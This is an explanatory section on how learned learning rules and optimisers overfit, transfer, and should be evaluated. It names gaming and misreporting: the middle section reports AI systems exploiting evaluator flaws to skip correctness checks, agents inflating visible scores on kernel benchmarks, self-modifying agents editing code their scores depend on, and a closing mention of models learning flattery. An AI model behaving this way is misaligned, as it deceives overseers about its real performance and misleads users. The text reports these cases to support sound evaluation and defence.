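The best evidence that reusing a test set often does little harm comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors can submit many times, and each time they see their score on the public part of the test set. A private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

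They found little overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and private accuracy was typically below one percentage point. The best submissions showed more small discrepancies than chance would predict, so there may have been some overfitting, but it rarely mattered. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One had a flawed split between public and private test data. In three others, the public or private set had about 200 examples or fewer. The fifth had thousands of brain recordings from only seven people, so its examples were far from independent.

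The large test sets explain much of this. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. The formula, which ignores adaptivity, allows an error of only 0.5 percentage points in that case. A speech-recognition competition is stronger evidence against overfitting because it had 24,263 submissions but only 3,171 public examples. The formula allows an error of 4.7 points for it, yet the top submissions did slightly better on the private test examples.

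Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting. That is easy when each example is a picture, but in an outer loop each example is a whole task on which an agent has to train, and a benchmark may contain 57 tasks or fewer. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that tuning an image classifier on a large validation set causes little overfitting, but weak evidence that a learning rule selected on a few dozen games has not overfit them.

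### Learners that fail outside their training tasks

Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that a change in the kind of data may be a bigger problem than reuse of the test set. An outer loop can overfit to its tasks even with an unlimited supply of them, if they all come from too narrow a range. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to learned learning algorithms on tasks outside the range they were trained on.

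RL² is a *recurrent* network, which means it has a memory. The outer loop trains its weights over many tasks and then freezes them, so in a new task the agent learns only through changes in its memory. In the simplest experiment, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a hidden goal on the edge. The goals lie in one quarter of the circle during meta-training and in a different quarter during the test.

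Xiong and colleagues scored each agent on a scale where 0 matches an untrained agent and 1 matches an agent trained from scratch on the new task. They compared frozen RL² with MAML, which keeps making ordinary gradient updates on the new task, and with a version of RL² that does the same.

| Change between training and test | RL², frozen | RL² with gradient updates | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in another part of the circle | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
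| The same, with a reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Running at different speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| From running at set speeds to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| From one simulated animal to another | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The frozen network usually did no better than an untrained agent. On the first task it did worse, probably because an agent that has learned to go left moves away from a goal on the right. VariBAD, which uses a recurrent network to work out which task it faces, failed in much the same way. Gradient updates restored much of the lost performance for both, and after these updates VariBAD matched or beat MAML on four of the five tests.

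The comparison gives the agents with gradient updates far more experience of the new task, since a frozen network adapts within a few episodes or not at all. It therefore shows that an agent with a general learning rule can eventually recover from poor meta-training, but not that MAML learns faster. MAML failed to recover in one case, where the reward appeared only near the goal. It kept exploring in the direction that had worked before and never found a reward to learn from.

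Training never rewarded the frozen network for going right, so more seeds or more left-hand goals would not have helped it. Likewise, more tests on the small tasks used in the search that found Lion could not have shown which programs would fail on larger tasks.

### Exploiting flaws in the scoring

A search can also raise its score by exploiting an error in the scoring program. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up *kernels*, small programs that do arithmetic on a graphics processor. It searched for faster programs rather than learning rules, but its outer loop was much the same, with an evaluator that checked each new kernel's answers and timed it.

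Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer produced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Outside researchers could not confirm the gains. Within days the company apologised and explained that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI's staff knew about the risk, because they had caught and discarded one kind of cheating before the announcement, but they still missed other cases.

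In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the difference only roughly measures the cheating, but most of the apparent gain was clearly false. The remaining gain suggests the search also produced some real improvements.

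Averaging over more seeds would not have exposed these kernels, since they got the same false result every time. Adding tasks scored by the same evaluator would not have removed the flaw. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. KernelBench's developers also tightened their tasks and tests. Their account, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, includes advice on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. A claimed 100-fold speed-up on a routine operation is a good reason to inspect the code by hand.

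Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports on thousands of attempts by agents to speed up kernels or improve algorithms, scored on both visible and hidden tests. On Kernel-Bench, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without improving the hidden one, and on ALE-Bench 46.8% did. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced it by 17 to 19 percentage points in some Kernel-Bench experiments but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench.

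The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its measure would also count an agent that overfitted to the visible tests without cheating. The distinction matters because more varied tests would fix overfitting but might not fix a bug in the evaluator.

Such bugs are common even in published benchmarks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. Leading language models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. That count is a minimum because it includes only the flaws those models found. The researchers propose automating repairs with a loop in which a "hacker" attacks the scoring program and a "fixer" patches the flaws.

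An outer loop tries thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, whether or not the scores are legitimate, so it tends to find benchmark flaws that a human tester would miss. Self-modifying agents can also change code that the score depends on, as EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The evaluator therefore has to be correct, and candidates must not be able to modify it. People also need to inspect the winning candidates before trusting their scores.

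## What makes a discovered rule work on new tasks

An outer loop can produce a rule that works only on its meta-training tasks, even with a correct evaluator and plenty of seeds. Researchers have tried to prevent this by choosing those tasks more carefully, restricting what the rule can respond to, and rejecting changes that add complexity for little gain.

### Choosing tasks where the rule falls short

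More varied tasks helped both Chalmers's formulas and DiscoRL, but random tasks may improve a rule very little. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) meta-trained LPG, the rule network that learned from toy environments, on different sets of grid worlds and tested it on simplified Atari games. Scores rose with the number of random levels, but five levels that people had designed to involve chance and delayed rewards led to higher scores than 64 random ones.

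Their method, GROOVE, finds useful levels automatically. When an agent finishes training on a level, GROOVE compares it with a second agent that the hand-designed method A2C has trained on the same level:

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{A2C}} - V_{\text{rule}}$$

Each $V$ is the return that the trained agent can expect. GROOVE keeps a store of up to 4,000 high-regret levels. New agents start on a stored level half the time and on a fresh random level otherwise. These invented levels show what it would store:

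| Level | Return with A2C | Return with the learned rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long maze | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the maze goes into the store. A method that selected tasks by low returns would instead choose the one with the walled-off goal, where no rule can learn anything.

Jackson and colleagues meta-trained GROOVE and LPG only on grid worlds. On new grid worlds, LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. On Atari, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 games, lower on 17 and the same on one. On four ProcGen games, chosen because A2C could learn them, GROOVE scored higher on two, lower on one and tied on one. GROOVE's better training levels therefore improved transfer to very different games, though both rules did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

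The choice of A2C for the comparison mattered. Jackson and colleagues also tried measuring regret against the best possible policy, which a program can calculate in a grid world, but the resulting rules did worse on all four simplified Atari games. They suggest that a perfect policy needs no training time, so this comparison favours levels that are too hard for any learner. PPO also worked less well than A2C, perhaps because LPG's form of update can reproduce A2C but not PPO. GROOVE therefore depends on a hand-designed algorithm to identify which levels are learnable, and it will overlook a level that A2C can't learn, even if a better rule could.

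Each regret score also requires two complete training runs. These runs take little compute in grid worlds, where all of meta-training took three hours on one graphics processor. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute to try the method with more complex training environments.

### Restricting what the rule can respond to

A rule can't fit a peculiarity of its training tasks if it has no way to detect it. Suppose the slot-machine player has a separate update for each machine, which it applies after a pull of that machine:

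$$\Delta Q_A = \alpha_A\,(r-Q_A) + b_A, \qquad \Delta Q_B = \alpha_B\,(r-Q_B) + b_B.$$

If A is the better machine in every training casino, the outer loop can make $b_A$ large and $b_B$ very negative. The player will then prefer A regardless of what the machines pay. Requiring $\alpha_A = \alpha_B$ and $b_A = b_B$ prevents this, because the player can then tell the machines apart only by their payouts. The update is then *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the machines' names swaps the two estimates and changes nothing else.

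LPG has this property by design. It receives neither the agent's observations nor the identity of the chosen action, so it can't store a fact such as "go left" or "red objects are good". The agent has to learn such facts in its own weights, which start afresh on every task. Oh and colleagues argue that this helps prevent overfitting.

RL², the recurrent network that failed outside its training tasks in Xiong and colleagues' tests, has no such restriction. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) built a symmetric version, SymLA, by replacing each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks share meta-parameters, so they all follow the same rule, but each has its own memory and can learn something different.

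Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained SymLA and RL² on three classic control tasks, including CartPole, and the two did about equally well. When they then shuffled the order of the observations and actions, SymLA did as well as before, but RL² failed. In another test, agents in a grid world gained a point for collecting a heart and lost one for collecting a trap. When the researchers swapped the two rewards, RL² kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned to collect traps.

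SymLA could also learn CartPole after meta-training only on a grid world, but RL² could not. Kirsch and colleagues made the transfer easier by rewarding every step towards the target in the grid world. They also mixed the grid world's observations at random for each agent, so that the inputs were continuous numbers like those in CartPole.

Symmetry slows learning on familiar tasks. With the original rewards, RL² collected hearts from the start, while SymLA had to learn in every lifetime that hearts were good. That experience is wasted if hearts are always good in the intended use. SymLA also takes more computation. With 16 memory cells in each tiny network, it runs about 256 times slower than an RL² network with as many weights as SymLA has tiny networks, though in practice SymLA may need fewer tiny networks than RL² needs weights.

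Symmetry doesn't prevent every kind of overfitting. SymLA can play any number of slot machines, but when Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained it on two machines, it did poorly with eight or more. When they meta-trained it on eight, it lost between 12 and 17 coins over 100 pulls, whether it had 2, 8, 10 or 12 machines to choose from.

### Penalising complicated changes

A simpler rule has fewer parts that can fit the training tasks by accident. For learning rules, the evidence that simplicity helps is mixed. Goldie and colleagues found that distilling a rule network sometimes improved transfer slightly, while some of the short formulas they fitted failed completely.

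A stronger result comes from a system that edits an agent's scaffold but not the model's weights or training rule. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes edits to the scaffold of an agent that runs on the same model, and the method restricts both which edits the model may propose and which ones the search accepts.

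Early in a run, a candidate may combine three or four edits. The limit falls to one by the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score. The proposing model also receives a record of every earlier attempt and a list of parts to delete because they have stopped helping. A separate critic reads each edit before testing and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.

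The search also limits how much extra computation a candidate may use. Before it starts, the researchers score the unchanged scaffold several times to measure the noise. A candidate that beats the current scaffold by more than the noise may use more tokens in proportion to its gain. On the programming benchmark, the allowed increase was 10% plus 25% for each additional success in 178 attempts. One early candidate had seven more successes, which allowed it 185% more tokens. It used 130% more, so the search accepted it. Another used 26% more tokens but had only three more successes, which was within the noise, so the search rejected it.

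Xia and colleagues tested the restrictions by removing them. The search chose scaffolds by their scores on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the chosen scaffolds on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of office work.

| Scaffold | Tasks used for selection | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
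| Evolved with no restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| All restrictions | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on the tasks used for selection but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. The search with all the restrictions gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks, so choosing between the two by selection score would have meant picking the one that improved less on new tasks.

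The full method also transferred in two other fields, though not always as well. In programming, it gained 6.0 points on the selection benchmark and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. In engineering design, it gained 4.9 points on the selection benchmark and 4.3 on a different one. When Xia and colleagues repeated the search for office work, the average on the three other benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as before. They don't report repeating the searches with fewer restrictions.

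Even the restricted scaffold used 55% more tokens than the original, so some of its gain probably came from extra computation. The method also needs people to set the allowances. It never changed a learning rule, so it provides only indirect evidence that similar restrictions would help a search for one.

### Keeping whole families of tasks for the test

All four evolved versions scored between 88.7 and 89.2 on new tasks from the same legal benchmark, so testing on those tasks alone would not have shown how much these scaffolds differed. Meta-Harness, an earlier method that Xia and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 89.2 there but only 40.6 on the other benchmarks. It added 730 words of instructions that restated how the legal benchmark grades answers, which helps with any task from that benchmark, including unseen ones, but not much elsewhere.

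*Bad Genius* (2026) describes the same problem in a question-answering benchmark and suggests another check. The tester keeps the held-out tasks but changes the procedure around them. If most of the gain disappears, the scaffold was relying on the procedure.

A learning rule can have the same weakness. Gaspard left four random games out of meta-training, and the discovered rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on them, about as much as on the training games. But it scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. The random games all had four actions, a reward at every step and episodes of 128 steps, whereas an Atari episode can last 27,000 actions. A test of broad transfer therefore has to hold out whole families of tasks, such as every game from one generator.

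### Protecting the test from repeated use

A test set loses its value if researchers keep checking it and adjusting the search in response. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits how much these checks reveal. Suppose a candidate scores 0.72 on the search data. If its score on the test set is close to that, Thresholdout returns 0.72, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If the test score is 0.60, Thresholdout returns 0.60 with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

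The protection depends on the amount of hidden data. A bound on how much the answers can reveal about any one example is $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $n$ is the number of hidden examples. With a budget of 10 and noise of 0.05, the bound is 0.04 for 10,000 examples, which is strong protection. For 15 environments it is about 27, which is no protection. An outer loop with so few test environments should use them only once.

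Changing the validation data during the search can also help. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) compares a fixed split of the data with a new random split for each setting. On a fixed split, a setting that happens to suit those examples keeps its advantage for the whole search. New splits gave much better final models when the search tested each setting on only one split, and about equal results otherwise. This fits Schneider and colleagues' mixed results on overtuning.

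### A protocol for 60 environments

Suppose a team has 60 environments in 12 families of five, where a family shares a simulator or a style of game. Before the search starts, the team assigns whole families at random to three stages:

| Stage | Families | Environments | Rules scored | Seeds per environment | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 7 | 35 | 50 in each of 20 generations | 1 | 14,000 |
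| Selection | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Final test | 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 300 |

In each generation, the search draws two environments from each of its seven families and scores all 50 rules on the same 14 environments, using new seeds. This makes the comparison within a generation fair, but the set of environments changes in the next generation.

The best rule from each generation goes on to the selection stage. This includes early winners because a search can start to overfit partway through, as the search for Lion did. The team then picks the rule with the highest average score on the ten selection environments. That average is likely to overstate the rule's true performance, because the top score among 20 candidates is partly due to luck.

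The final test compares the chosen rule with the best hand-designed one. If agents need their step size tuned on each new task, both rules get the same number of extra tuning runs. The team runs this test once and publishes the result. If the discovered rule loses, the team can improve the search but then needs new test environments.

Selection and testing take less than a tenth of the 15,300 runs. Their main drawback is that the search can't use 25 of the environments. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which setting aside a selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning. *HarnessCompass* (2026) had enough programming tasks to search on 50 and keep 450 for its test, but few collections of training environments are that large.

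A small test also gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the new rule's lead over the hand-designed one varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 15 independent environments, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11. If the five environments in a family always give the same result, the test has only three independent measurements, and the margin is about 0.5. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) has the same problem. It split 89 command-line tasks into 45 for search, 10 for selection and 34 for testing, and found no significant gain from evolving a scaffold. But each test task accounts for about three percentage points of the score, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

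*Nested evaluation* tests on all 12 families without adding environments. The team divides the families into four groups of three and runs the whole search four times, each time holding out a different group for the final test and using the other nine families for search and selection. If the four searches were independent, testing on 12 families instead of three would reduce the margin from 0.5 to about 0.13. The searches share many training environments, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

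Nested evaluation takes 61,200 runs instead of 15,300. It produces four rules, and their average result measures how well the search procedure works rather than how good any one rule is. It also shows how much the outcome varies from one search to the next, which most researchers don't check. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems that their developers described as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full search.

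### When no benchmark resembles the intended use

Suppose all 60 environments are casinos where the machines pay at once, but the team wants to use its rule in a casino where payouts arrive ten pulls late. The rule will credit each payout to the machine the player has just pulled, which may be the wrong one. No split of the 60 casinos would reveal this problem, because none of them pays late. GROOVE could not find a late-paying casino unless its generator could produce one, and a symmetric rule would make the same mistake with both machines. The final test would give a precise and favourable result, but only for casinos that pay at once.

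Experiments on learning rules provide little evidence about gaps this wide. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained rules on grid worlds and tested them on ten very different environments, including a simulated humanoid robot. They left the results out of their main comparison because they considered the gap unrealistic and doubted the conclusions would be useful.

The team can list how the intended use differs from the benchmarks and build a test for each difference, such as a simulated casino with late payouts. These tests cover only the differences that someone has thought of. To find the others, the team has to try the discovered rule in the real casino with small bets, alongside a hand-designed rule that can take over if the discovered one fails.

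## The argument that search will replace hand-designed learning algorithms

Some researchers expect outer loops to take over the design of learning algorithms. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues for "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for a network's architecture, learning algorithm and training environments until they produced an AI at least roughly as intelligent as a person. Oh and colleagues make the narrower claim, based on DiscoRL, that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. They call learning the algorithm itself the "next natural step" after learned parts replaced other hand-made ones.

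Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Given enough data and computation, learned parts do better than the hand-made parts they replace.
2. A learning algorithm is a part of this kind.
3. The space that an outer loop searches contains better algorithms than people have designed, and the loop can find them.
4. An algorithm found on some tasks also works on others.
5. Over many uses, the algorithm saves more than the search cost.

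Clune thinks this path is more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but he is very uncertain and expects hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term. He also cites biological evolution, a simple outer loop that produced human intelligence. Evolution proves that such a process can work, but Clune acknowledges that it used an unfathomable amount of computation, so it doesn't prove that people could feasibly run one.

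### Where learned parts have won

Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Researchers first tried to program whole vision systems by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too. These networks performed better and adapted to a wider range of tasks. Speech recognition and translation went through a similar shift.

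Clune's example of neural architectures has held up less well. In 2019, an automated search had produced the best architecture for ImageNet. But people designed the transformer, and most large language models still use versions of it.

A search also has less data to work with when it looks for a learning algorithm than when it looks for image features. ImageNet has more than a million labelled pictures, while the search for Disco57 had 57 games. Clune proposes generating the training environments automatically, as GROOVE later did with grid worlds. The generator then needs a way to score the environments it makes, and Clune says he has no settled answer for what that should be. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than new agents do and find it neither too easy nor too hard.

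### Who defines the search space

Joel Lehman, an AI researcher, questioned the third premise in a 2025 commentary on DiscoRL in *Nature*. In his view, DiscoRL's main conceptual advance was its human-designed search space, which was large enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough for the outer loop to search. A radically different kind of reinforcement learning would lie outside that space until someone had the insight to expand it. The search for Lion had the same limitation, since it could not find an optimiser that needed matrix multiplication.

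Clune accepts that people would still choose some building blocks, such as the kinds of neuron a network can use, but expects an AI-generating algorithm to need fewer of them than hand design does. He adds that a search could eventually choose these too. That would require another level of search, and each level adds computation.

Lehman also doubts that meta-gradients can keep producing new ideas. They improve one rule through many small steps, which seems to him unlikely to lead to "boundless innovation". Small steps did take DiscoRL from a random rule to a form of bootstrapping that nobody had programmed. But a gradient cannot reach a better kind of algorithm if everything in between performs worse, much as Avida's organisms struggled to cross valleys of low fitness. Lehman's objection therefore applies more to endless invention than to finding one good rule.

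Lehman suggests language models as an alternative, because they can write code and might explore algorithms more like a community of researchers. In 2025 he thought most researchers favoured this approach, though he found it hard to predict which approach would succeed. A language model can write almost any program, so its search space is far larger than DiscoRL's. In practice it explores only part of that space, and even the boldest submissions to AI4AI-Bench used known methods.

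### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the fourth premise, that a discovered algorithm will work on other tasks. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997. Suppose a search tests candidates from a finite list, and let $f$ be one way of assigning a score to every candidate. For any two search methods $a$ and $b$ that never test the same candidate twice,

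$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, b),$$

where $d_m$ is the sequence of scores that a method sees in its first $m$ tests, and the sum covers every possible assignment of scores. If all assignments count equally, no method does better on average than any other, including random search.

Suppose a table lists in advance whether each of two slot machines will pay a coin on each of 100 pulls, and every possible table is equally likely. Whatever the player has seen so far, each machine has a 50% chance of paying on the next pull, so every learning rule wins 50 coins on average. A player who leaves a machine whenever it pays does as well as one who stays with it.

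No outer loop can find a rule that beats the others across all these tables, but nearly all of them are random noise. One machine pays at least 65 times and the other at most 35 in only about one table in 160,000. In a casino where the machines pay 75% and 25% of the time, almost every table looks like that, so a player can learn from past payouts.

The theorem therefore rules out a learning algorithm that is best for every possible task, but one algorithm can still be better than another on tasks that share a structure. The theorem also applies to hand-designed rules, so it is no reason to prefer them. A discovered rule can transfer to new tasks if they share the regularities it relies on, and only experiments can show whether they do. DiscoRL's results vary with the tasks and the set-up.

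### VeLO and the cost of a general optimiser

Optimisers are a good test of the fifth premise, because nearly every neural network needs one and a small saving could add up over many runs. The largest attempt to learn a general optimiser was VeLO, which Metz and colleagues published in 2022. In VeLO, a recurrent network takes statistics about each layer of the model being trained and generates a tiny network that updates the layer's individual weights. The outer loop trained VeLO with evolution strategies on thousands of tasks and took about 4,000 TPU-months.

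If the search costs $C$ and each later training run costs $c$, a fractional saving of $s$ per run repays the search after

$$n = \frac{C}{s\,c}$$

runs. For runs that cost one TPU-month each, a 10% saving would repay VeLO after 40,000 runs. That could be a reasonable investment for a tool the whole field uses. But Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, point out that the savings have to come from new tasks, since the outer search has already produced good solutions to its training tasks.

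VeLO's developers claimed that it needed no hyperparameter tuning and was at least four times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on half the tasks in their own test suite. Rezk and colleagues compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings on four other tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet pictures and predicting the properties of molecules. The scores below measure how quickly each optimiser reached a target, and 1 means it was fastest on every task.

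| Optimiser | Target on training data | Target on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, set for a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The other two optimisers, both forms of gradient descent with momentum, scored 0 throughout.

VeLO did poorly on training data, although its outer loop had optimised training loss. It did best on validation data, which usually matters more to users. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly because VeLO takes longer per step, so it completed fewer steps in the time allowed and had less chance to overfit. When they compared optimisers by steps instead of time, VeLO's validation score fell to 0.39, below Adam's 0.50, though the version set for a shorter run scored 0.59. These results cast doubt on a general fourfold speed-up, but VeLO was not slower in every respect.

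VeLO did need tuning, because a user has to tell it how many steps the training will last. When given the full length, it reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for clicks. When given a length 25% shorter, it reached the target for clicks but missed the one for molecules. On ImageNet, VeLO reached a validation accuracy of 73.2% with its better setting, while a comparison run with tuned hyperparameters reached 77.5%.

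### Cheaper learned optimisers

Later learned optimisers took far less compute to produce. *Celo* (2025) describes one that needed 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, and Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) cut this to 4.5 GPU-hours in *Celo2*. Saving 10% on ten-GPU-hour runs would recover that compute after five runs. This estimate excludes the compute used on the many trial versions that Moudgil and colleagues compared before choosing the design.

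Celo2 learned from four small image-classification tasks with 8 by 8 pixel images. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those tasks, and did better than VeLO and a tuned AdamW. VeLO had failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million weights. On Atari games, agents trained with Celo2 did about as well as those trained with AdamW, while VeLO's agents stopped improving at much lower scores. These results support the claim that a learned rule can transfer, even from tasks that need little compute and are very different from the new ones.

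Celo2 succeeds partly because it leaves some decisions to people, including the step size, which the user still tunes. Moudgil and colleagues report that the original Celo, which also learned a step-size schedule, failed to generalise to large tasks. Celo2 rescales every learned update to a standard size and uses a hand-designed operation from Muon to balance the update across directions. A version with a fully learned rule was also stable on a language model with 124 million weights, but adding the hand-designed parts improved it.

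The comparison with Muon shows that the learned part may add little. On the 124-million-weight model, one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in the update that went into the balancing step. The two effectively tied, with a final loss of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The standard version of Celo2 had a higher loss, 3.3679. The balancing step also made Celo2's runs take about 1.3 times as long as AdamW's for the same number of steps, so Celo2 finishes sooner only if it needs at least 23% fewer steps.

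More computation might improve learned optimisers further. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that its optimisers, also meta-trained on four tiny image tasks, generalised less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. It argues that large-scale meta-training is crucial for broader generalisation. But VeLO was meta-trained at large scale, and Celo2 transferred better with a tiny fraction of that meta-training, mainly because people had redesigned what its network could output.

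### Comparisons on equal terms

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how quickly a training algorithm brings several neural networks to set levels of performance on the same hardware. Its *self-tuning* track is the closest test of what learned optimisers are meant to do. Each entry must handle every task without outside tuning, and any time it spends adjusting itself counts towards its result.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had eight main tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW, a hand-designed method that averages weights instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, won with a score of 0.85 out of 1. A standard baseline scored 0.82. Moudgil entered two versions of a learned optimiser that was meta-trained on small tasks, and they scored 0.14 and 0.09. The better version earned credit on three tasks,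 where it took 2 to 3.5 times as long as the baseline.

Those entries predate Celo2, and no neural learned optimiser competed in the next round, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, describe. It had 13 entries and nine tasks, and each entry had to use one set of hyperparameters throughout. Lion was the only entry whose update rule came from an automated search. These are four of the results:

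| Entry | Rank | Score | Targets reached, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 1 | 0.57 | 6 |
| A well-tuned equivalent of AdamW | 2 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Muon | 6 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Lion | 11 | 0.28 | 4 |

Lion reached the target on four tasks. It was faster than the AdamW equivalent on two of them and slower on the other two. It ranked much lower mainly because it missed two targets that the AdamW entry reached.

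The ranking depends on hyperparameters and implementation as well as on the rule. A second version of Muon, written in a different framework, came tenth. Changing only the hyperparameters of one Muon implementation raised its score from 0.31 to 0.42. Lion's result is therefore weak evidence against its formula, but it counts against the idea that a discovered optimiser automatically needs less tuning.

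Self-tuning methods could still improve a lot. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50. In a separate test of 100 settings per optimiser, Muon kept only 47% of its speed, and NAdamW kept 66%, when a single setting was used for all tasks instead of the best setting for each. A learned optimiser that adjusted itself to each task might recover some of this loss, but none has yet done so in the competition.

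### Rules that nobody can read

Even a rule that wins such a competition may be hard to inspect. Goldie and colleagues consider learned rules that are neural networks almost completely uninterpretable. They find rules written by language models easy to understand, partly because the model outputs a written explanation with each proposal. Formulas fitted to a network fall in between, since they often contain many unexplained constants. But the two more readable forms failed in tests with many inputs, so choosing one may mean accepting worse performance.

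People can sometimes spot a fault in a formula before they train an agent with it. For example, they can see from the extra term in DQNReg that the rule will push value estimates downwards. With a rule network, they have to discover such effects by experiment, and may miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

Clune accepts that AI-generating algorithms would probably produce systems we don't understand, and proposes studying them as neuroscientists study brains. Lu and colleagues went further by turning LPO's network into a short formula, but that network controlled only one small part of PPO.

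Another reply is that a readable learning rule does not make the trained agent readable. PPO is a short formula, yet the agents it trains are large neural networks whose decisions are hard to explain. This is true, but if the learning rule is also a neural network, there is a second network to investigate when an agent behaves badly.

### Progress that outpaces preparation

Lehman thinks AI will probably play a growing part in designing AI algorithms. He finds this exciting but worrying, because it could speed up a technology that already has a huge effect on society, and society is almost certainly not ready for what might follow. Better learning algorithms would make each training run more productive, and automated design would free researchers for other work.

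The gains so far are modest. In the first AlgoPerf competition, a hand-designed algorithm won the track that allowed external tuning, training networks about 28% faster than the baseline. Lehman himself says DiscoRL does not mean we are close to self-improving algorithms that need no human guidance. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found no proof of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

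But these replies are about current systems. Anyone who accepts all five premises expects search to overtake human designers, and so can't dismiss the concern just because this hasn't happened yet. The amount of computation required might leave more time to prepare. In 2019, Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would need far more computation than was available. However, Celo2 suggests that the computation needed for at least one part of the process can fall quickly.

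### Better learning from a bad reward

Finding a better learning algorithm does not solve the problem of choosing what an agent should learn to do. Lehman points out that designing good rewards for complex real-world tasks is still unsolved, and that current meta-learning methods don't address it. His example is a language model that learns to flatter people because they give flattering answers better feedback, even when those answers are less accurate.

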